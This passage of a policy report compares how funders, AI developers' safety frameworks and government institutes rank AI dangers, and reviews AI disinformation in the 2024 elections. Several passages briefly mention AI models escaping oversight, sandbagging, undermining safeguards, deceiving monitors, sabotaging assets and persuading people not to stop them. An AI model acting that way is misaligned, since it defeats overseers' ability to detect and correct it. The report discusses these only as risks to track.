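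Those grants are far from all the money in each field, since AI companies and government institutes test agents too. If the grants were all of it, the next dollar would do about 13 times as much good in an average area of the call as in agent benchmarks, assuming equal importance and tractability. A good agent benchmark also helps with work on cyberattack, AI research automation and loss of control. Assigning the whole $25 million to one of these dangers would make that danger look better funded than it is, and assigning it to all three would count the money three times.

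A fuller estimate would add research grants from the UK AI Security Institute and from the fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It would also include companies' spending on their own safeguards, which is hard to see from outside. Gekker and colleagues searched for public evidence of existing work and warn that they probably missed confidential projects in industry and government. The undercount is likely to be largest for biological weapons and cyberattack, where developers pay for filters, testers and monitoring themselves, so counting only grants would make those dangers look more neglected than they are.

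Philanthropy has paid for some of the basic research on loss of control. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to escape oversight. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Developers also have an interest in this work, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company facing regulation may prefer its models to look less capable. It then has little reason to pay for tests that reveal hidden abilities, which makes outside funding more important.

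Misinformation is a harder case because the United States lost research capacity in it in 2024 and 2025. Past spending doesn't shrink when a research group closes, so a formula based on total spending to date would give the same result as before. A formula based on annual spending would make the field look more neglected. In the invented example, cutting the manipulation budget from 10 to 5 would raise the value of the next million from 0.40 to 0.80.

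That holds only if tractability stays the same, and it may not. When a research group closes, its staff move on and its access to platform data may end, so a new group must first rebuild both. If the money disappeared because of political opposition, new grants may face the same opposition. But a modest grant that keeps an experienced team together could achieve far more than the same sum two years later. A funder would have to ask the researchers which of these applies, because it can't tell from the budget figures alone.

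## How did AI developers change the dangers they track?

The categories that AI developers track in their safety frameworks show which dangers they put first, though developers don't publish scores like a funder's. A company may still work on an unlisted danger, but then no test result obliges it to act. OpenAI listed persuasion in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to its list five months later.

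### OpenAI's first list

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had four risk levels, from low to critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or below in every category to be released, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI explained that one category was enough to stop a model because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so it was safer not to wait for them all to rise together.

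OpenAI defined the levels for persuasion mostly by comparison with people. A low-risk model was about as convincing as a poor article, and a medium-risk one as convincing as an ordinary op-ed or a chat with a random person. A high-risk model matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

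The worry was partly about cost, because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as talking to voters one at a time, while a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing.

OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected the list to be incomplete. It therefore planned to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified.

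### The 2025 revision

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI research automation, which it calls AI self-improvement. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development.

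OpenAI moved self-improvement from the autonomy category into its own category because a sudden acceleration in AI research could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. It made the rest of autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, a "research category". OpenAI studies the dangers in these categories and tries to develop tests for them, but has not set High and Critical thresholds. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are also research categories.

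OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to the research categories, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study it. A danger can therefore leave the tracked list even if it is still severe.

OpenAI gave three reasons for putting persuasion in neither group. It already prohibits customers from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It also thinks many of the problems need solutions across society, such as a technical standard for recording where media came from, which it helps develop through the industry group C2PA. Finally, it says persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion.

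Platforms are better placed than developers to stop influence operations, which is a reason for platforms to provide most of the safeguards. OpenAI could still measure how persuasive its models are.

### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In its explanation, OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm but does not assess persuasion against each of the five criteria.

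*Plausible* means someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion meets this criterion. For example, a government could use a model to hold private conversations with millions of people in a neighbouring country and stir up ethnic violence that kills thousands. This path is less direct than the one from a recipe to a nerve agent, because it depends on many people's decisions, but OpenAI requires only a path, and its own 2023 levels came close to describing one.

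Persuasion has a harder time meeting the *measurable* criterion. OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but that is weak evidence of whether a campaign would start a riot. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher defended the removal of persuasion partly on these grounds.

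Persuasion probably fails this test, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI removed it altogether. Research categories are partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. By that standard, persuasion belonged in a research category along with self-replication.

*Severe* means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A stolen election, the harm people most often fear from political manipulation, might cause neither, so it doesn't count unless it leads to something like a war or a financial crisis. Everyday propaganda wouldn't count either. The ethnic violence in the example would, and OpenAI requires only one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm.

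A risk is *net new* if nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. Governments already ran large propaganda operations in 2021, but a small extremist group could not have afforded ten thousand skilled writers. If a model now does their work for almost nothing, as OpenAI expected in 2023, then persuasion qualifies as net new.

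The last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, requires that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Influence campaigns usually take weeks or months, during which journalists can expose them and platforms can remove the accounts. But OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which isn't instantaneous either, because the damage might be irremediable. Damage from persuasion could also be irremediable if the people it convinced no longer wanted to reverse the result.

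Whether persuasion passes these tests therefore depends largely on the level of persuasion. A model that writes ordinary op-eds fails at least the tests of severity and irremediable harm, while one at the old critical level could pass every test except measurability. OpenAI said in the same document that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so it was judging the other categories by what future models might do. Excluding persuasion because today's propaganda is tolerable would hold it to a stricter standard than those categories.

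### The critics

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which Meta had proposed first, was the only technical ground for dropping persuasion. He agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he argues that a very persuasive model might persuade people not to try to stop it, and could also convince its users that it wasn't especially persuasive.

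Mowshowitz also objected to OpenAI dropping "unknown unknowns" as a category. OpenAI still reviews its list periodically, but it now adds a danger only after someone has identified it. He thought self-replication should have stayed on the tracked list too, because autonomy was improving quickly.

His argument about persuasion is strong for a model at the old critical level, but there was little sign of such a model. In the experiments that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, AI-written text was about as persuasive as human-written text, roughly the medium level of 2023. OpenAI would have released a model at that level anyway, so the removal probably made little difference to releases at first. But OpenAI gave up the warning it would have had if a later model became much more persuasive, and its commitment to hold that model back.

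The experts in Fortune's article had other complaints. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, said OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. She was in effect objecting to counting only very large totals. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue.

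Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happened with persuasion, because a company that stops testing also stops producing the evidence. OpenAI's monitoring provides some evidence, since it can reveal that a customer is running an influence operation, but only after the model is on sale.

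### Fifty deaths or thousands

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold for severe harm. Its severe harms include more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for two weeks, killed 200 patients and cost $3 billion would be severe under this definition but not under the 2025 one, which OpenAI still uses in the Preparedness Framework.

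The definitions also differ in how they weigh money against lives. The Delphi study equated one death with a $100,000 loss. OpenAI's 2025 definition treats hundreds of billions of dollars in losses as comparable to thousands of deaths, which implies very roughly $100 million per death. A danger that mostly costs people money, such as AI-assisted fraud, therefore looks far less serious by OpenAI's standard than by the Delphi panel's.

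The definition also requires the harm to come "from a single incident". If a chatbot encouraged 60 suicides in 60 different homes over a year, the deaths would exceed the definition's threshold but would hardly count as one incident. Harms spread over many people and months, as emotional harm usually is, can be large in total without meeting this part of the definition.

Harmful manipulation is nevertheless on the 2026 list, because OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU's manipulation category covers election interference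 and other coordinated campaigns to distort public opinion, whether or not anyone dies.

The Code might have been weaker. Goldman and Kahn noted that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament worried that the draft at the time had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI does much less about manipulation than about the other three categories. For each of those three, it has three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to it "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

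OpenAI could have set provisional levels for manipulation, so the newness of the subject isn't a convincing reason for leaving them out. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it wrote all three, from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one that monitors cannot reliably catch. It had also written four levels for persuasion in 2023, which it could have revised. The law put manipulation back on a list, but it did not restore a level at which OpenAI has to act.

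### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which it said built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Google doesn't define severe harm by a number of deaths or dollars, so it has more room than OpenAI to count damage to a political system as severe.

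Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the manipulation threshold but labels it exploratory. Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other dangers and that society can defend itself. For this reason, Google does not recommend very expensive protection against the theft of a manipulative model, but it still includes manipulation in its framework. This is a more sensible use of the argument than leaving manipulation out, because a slow danger may justify cheaper safeguards, but a company still needs to know when a model becomes dangerous.

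Google's priorities are clearest in the security it recommends for a model's parameters. It uses a RAND scale on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google recommends a level slightly above 2 for models that cross its thresholds for manipulation, cyberattack or weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. AI research automation ranks highest by this measure because a thief could use such a model to reach many other dangerous capabilities.

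Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked capability levels", which give earlier warning of harms that are significant but not severe. Google has set one for weapons and one for models that might evade oversight, but not yet one for manipulation. An early warning might be especially useful for manipulation because the severe threshold is hard to test.

Anthropic's list is narrower. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic training make known weapons and one for AI that helps well-funded teams develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended) that have access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

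Anthropic has no threshold for manipulating the public. It considers manipulation only as part of misalignment, where a developer may need evidence that its models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. It also has no threshold for cyberattack, although this is one of the fastest-growing capabilities and Anthropic has spent heavily on helping defenders. A company's list of thresholds therefore doesn't fully show where it puts its effort.

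Much of this is because Anthropic defines catastrophe as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and covers legal definitions such as California's in separate documents.

The table compares the frameworks.

| Framework | Cyberattack | Weapons | AI research automation | Manipulation |
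|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2023 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked as part of autonomy | Tracked as persuasion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2025 | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked | Tracked | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Governance, 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Part of loss of control | Listed, no tiers |
| Google, version 3.1, 2026 | One threshold | One threshold and an early warning | Two thresholds | One exploratory threshold |
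| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | No threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold | No threshold |

All five companies cover weapons and AI research automation. They disagree most about manipulation, and OpenAI's two current documents differ on it. The companies seem to disagree mainly about whether a list should include harms that are slow, political and hard to test. If manipulation were just less dangerous than the rest, they would probably agree more.

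### What a listing commits a company to

Companies have also changed what they promise to do about the dangers they list. In 2025 OpenAI added a rule that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To use the rule, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm that this has happened, admit publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned of a race to the bottom.

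Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

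Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. The worry is reasonable, but acting on it weakens thresholds when they matter most, because competition is likely to be fiercest when models are becoming dangerous.

### Two declarations in 2026

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

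The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether these rules met the Critical standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed the framework exactly. It did act before it was certain that the model could break into critical systems, which is better than waiting for proof.

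*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold does not require a model that could replace the company's researchers.

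"Twice the normal rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A company moving at twice that rate would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not achieve this, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

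Anthropic said it based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the decision reflected where the company's research is heading.

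A company can act earlier if a threshold counts as met once the company expects to cross it. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and in an earlier version of the filing Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, for example, can be reached in two ways. One is for OpenAI to develop each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, for several months in a row. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations would pass before OpenAI knew it had crossed that line. The other way, a superhuman AI researcher, is meant to give earlier warning.

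The disadvantage is that outsiders have to trust a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned against that view.

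For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and tests of its models' alignment. Three weeks after the declaration, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

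Anthropic's current policy allows it to pause but contains no general requirement to do so when a model crosses a threshold. Amodei's essay was the second part of an argument for slowing AI development that he had begun in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also called for guardrails on AI in it. Rules that applied to every developer would answer the objection that had led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

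## Why did government AI safety institutes turn towards national security?

In 2025, the UK and the US took the word "safety" out of the names of the institutes they had set up to test leading AI models, and gave priority to weapons, cyberattacks and other security threats. The UK said its institute would not focus on bias or free speech, and the White House told officials to remove references to misinformation from the government's main guidance on AI risk.

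### The UK institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists concerns including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the military's science laboratory.

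In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the main changes were the crime team and the explicit exclusion of bias and free speech from its work.

Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Parliament ten days later. His department would handle bias through other programmes, including one that supports new ways to reduce discrimination. He had told AISI to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, which kept loss of control within the institute's remit. Misinformation appears in neither document, though Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against the country's "democratic values", and that could cover influence operations.

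### The US centre and the Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for measurement standards. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, search foreign systems for backdoors (hidden means of access), and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

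The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that have good tests, much as OpenAI's requirement that a tracked danger be measurable does.

Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he did not rule out any subject by name. The White House did so seven weeks later in its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, to eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

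CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. In August 2026, over a year after the instruction, the online version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that an update was in progress. The instruction had therefore changed the guidance little, but NIST's staff learned from it which subjects their superiors did not want them to work on.

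The administration was still interested in what models tell people. Under the plan, CAISI would examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and federal agencies would buy only models "free from top-down ideological bias". Both require someone to judge whether a model's answers are politically slanted, so they are still tests for bias, but for different kinds of bias than those that worried the previous administration.

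The plan keeps some other work by presenting it as security research. It calls for a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. That research is also relevant to loss of control. The plan treats deepfakes mainly as a problem for the courts and suggests that NIST develop a benchmark for detecting fake evidence. This might help judges identify doctored recordings, but it probably wouldn't help voters do so.

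### The international network

In November 2024, government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement, the members said they aimed to advance AI safety, help society understand the risks and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

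The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the new name reflects a priority of keeping measurement science up to date with the technology. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

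The network turned towards measurement methods more than towards national security. Methods may have been the easiest thing for its members to agree on, since they don't share a list of dangers. For example, the EU's code for developers covers harmful manipulation, while CAISI's list does not. Two governments can agree on how many times to repeat a test even if they disagree about what to test for. But a network that works only on measurement will probably help most with the dangers that are already easy to measure.

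### American policy in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

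Only cyber capability counts towards this designation. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not qualify. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These defensive measures may matter more than the tests, because slow patching was the main weakness in Anthropic's programme for defenders.

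Developers choose whether to hand over an unreleased model, but the NSA has to build its tests whatever companies think. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the NSA's oversight as the one part of the system with no opt-out, which is true only in that sense. Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August and had not published it by 10 September.

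At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term, so NIST retitled its AI page *Super intelligence*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

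On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to build on the accord. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). If he does, the companies would have a large say in which dangers the standards cover.

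### Did growing capabilities cause the change?

In his letter, Kyle explained the turn by saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months. AISI's later figures for biology and hacking support his claim about the trend.

This is a good reason to spend more on weapons and cyberattack risks. It does not explain why the UK ruled out work on bias, since bias did not become less of a problem when models got better at biology, or why it chose to include fraud and child sexual abuse. Those seem to have been added because of the harm they cause and because the Home Office already deals with them.

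The best US evidence for this explanation comes from 2026. Lutnick's announcement had cited no measurements, and the administration had spent 2025 promising to remove red tape. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and within two months Trump had signed an order on testing models for hacking ability before release. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in CPO Magazine, said that Mythos had accelerated the administration's return to such scrutiny. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before deployment. That slightly overstates the change, because CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Still, a government that disliked regulation moved towards oversight when models' hacking ability jumped, and it did so only for that capability.

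### Politics and competition

A change of government is a weak explanation for the UK's turn, because Labour had been in power for seven months by February 2025, with Kyle as technology secretary throughout. Ruling out "freedom of speech" would have pleased an American administration that complained about censorship, but Kyle's stated reason, for which he cited no polling, was that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

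Politics explains much more of the shift in the US, at least when it comes to what the government dropped. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden listed discrimination, bias and disinformation alongside risks to national security. Trump revoked that order, and the Action Plan targeted the same subjects in NIST's guidance. But his administration kept the security tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that testing models before release began under Biden.

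Observers drew opposite conclusions from the renaming of the American institute, and both sides were partly right. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. The technical work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, but the government's stated purpose for it changed considerably.

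The clearest sign of competition with China is how light the American rules are. Trump postponed the 2026 order in May, citing the risk of slowing American developers, according to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some in industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. Rivalry with China also explains CAISI's work on Chinese models, including the assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities that it published with AISI in July 2026. But the rivalry gives no particular reason to care about biological weapons, because a terrorist could make them with an American model as easily as with a Chinese one.

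In Britain, the equivalent motive was the wish for economic growth. Kyle announced AISI's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the economy. In his Munich speech, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he added that none of the benefits were possible without dealing with the risks. A minister who wants companies to adopt AI quickly may find tests for bias less attractive than tests for help with nerve agents, because tests for bias could affect any bank or employer that uses AI, while the nerve agent tests affect very few businesses.

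### What only governments know

Governments also have knowledge that others lack. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret, which was one reason OpenAI stopped tracking its models' nuclear capabilities. A university can study whether chatbots discriminate, but it can't legally check a model's answers against a classified weapons design. On this view, public institutes should do the work that nobody else can.

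That fits the UK well. AISI works with the military's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and it formed closer ties with crime and defence officials when it was renamed. It fits CAISI less well, since Lutnick asked the centre to lead *unclassified* evaluations, with help from the intelligence agencies. When the US set up classified tests in 2026, it gave the NSA the job of deciding which models they covered.

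Secrecy makes it harder for others to rank dangers. AISI publishes its estimates of how fast AI's hacking ability is growing, so a funder or a hospital can use them. A classified threshold might be more accurate and harder for developers to train towards, but a hospital couldn't use it for planning.

### Did the work change as much as the name?

AISI's research remained broader than the announcement suggested. The institute kept a team on human influence, and after the change it published the persuasion experiments and the survey of emotional reliance on chatbots described earlier. It also continued to test for sandbagging and self-replication. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without limiting this to security. It has also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

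This breadth depends on the institute's own choices. In his announcement, Kyle left AISI room to study persuasion but did not ask it to, and a future director with a smaller budget could close the human influence team without breaking any promise. AISI's work on emotional reliance is optional in the same way as a developer's research on a danger it leaves off its tracked list.

### Specialists and gaps

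Specialisation has considerable advantages. Few people can test a model's knowledge of virology, and an institute that also had to judge hiring software and political speech would have fewer of them for each job. A narrow remit may also help an institute survive politically. The American institute outlasted the administration that created it, while the executive order behind much of that administration's AI policy did not. This is only one case, but an institute that had published reports on misinformation would have been an easier target in 2025.

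One critic of the change, quoted by UKAuthority, welcomed action on crime but said that cutting bias from AISI's scope risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the partnership with the defence laboratory was part of a move to use leading models in national security, where the models' own weaknesses could be dangerous. An institute that helps the military adopt AI may also find it awkward to report that the AI is unsafe.

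Kyle answered that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. Those programmes support remedies and encourage responsible adoption, but he did not say that anyone would test leading models for bias before release. This gap seems small, because universities and journalists can test public models for bias without secret knowledge.

The US has a larger gap in its coverage of manipulation and emotional harm. CAISI's stated priorities are cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the NSA measures hacking. CAISI does look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems, but that task would not cover a covert campaign run by an American group with an American model. Ferguson's seat on the task force offers one possible way to address companion chatbots, since the FTC enforces consumer protection law and can act against companies that deceive their customers. But neither the executive order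 nor CAISI's mandate assigns anyone to test new models before release for their effect on lonely people.

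## What did AI disinformation do in the 2024 elections and since?

Around two billion people were able to vote in 2024, the first major election year since the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who studied those elections found plenty of AI-generated fakes but no good evidence that they had changed a national result. A few months after the elections, in 2025, OpenAI and the US government gave misinformation lower priority.

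### What people feared

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious risk of the next two years. It linked the danger to AI and to the coming elections, where false stories might lead to unrest. The ranking was a forecast, based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and industry leaders. AI researchers were also worried about the spread of false information. In a large survey cited in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, 86% of them were significantly or extremely concerned about AI's role in it.

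In the same month as the ranking, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire's Democratic primary received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote, according to Carr and Köhler's *AI-pocalypse*. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme on that scale.

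### What researchers counted

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, tracked the elections through its security research centre, CETaS. In May 2024 CETaS reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections, as Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* reports. The US presidential election had far more such cases, though CETaS called the volume moderate.

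Sam Stockwell, who led this research, told the UK Parliament in January 2025 that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. His submission, *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gives two main reasons. AI fakes were rare compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched the fakes often already agreed with their message.

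For the US election, CETaS also commissioned data on how three well-known deepfakes spread. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of the study, describes two of them. A parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it. Its ten most influential sharers were all prominent right-leaning Americans, with no sign of bots. The other showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Three news organisations and a fact-checker were among its ten most influential sharers, because they were reporting that it was fake.

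This tracking shows who spread the fakes, but not whether they changed anyone's vote. In a separate survey, 48% of US respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice. That isn't strong evidence of an effect, since people are poor judges of what influences their decisions.

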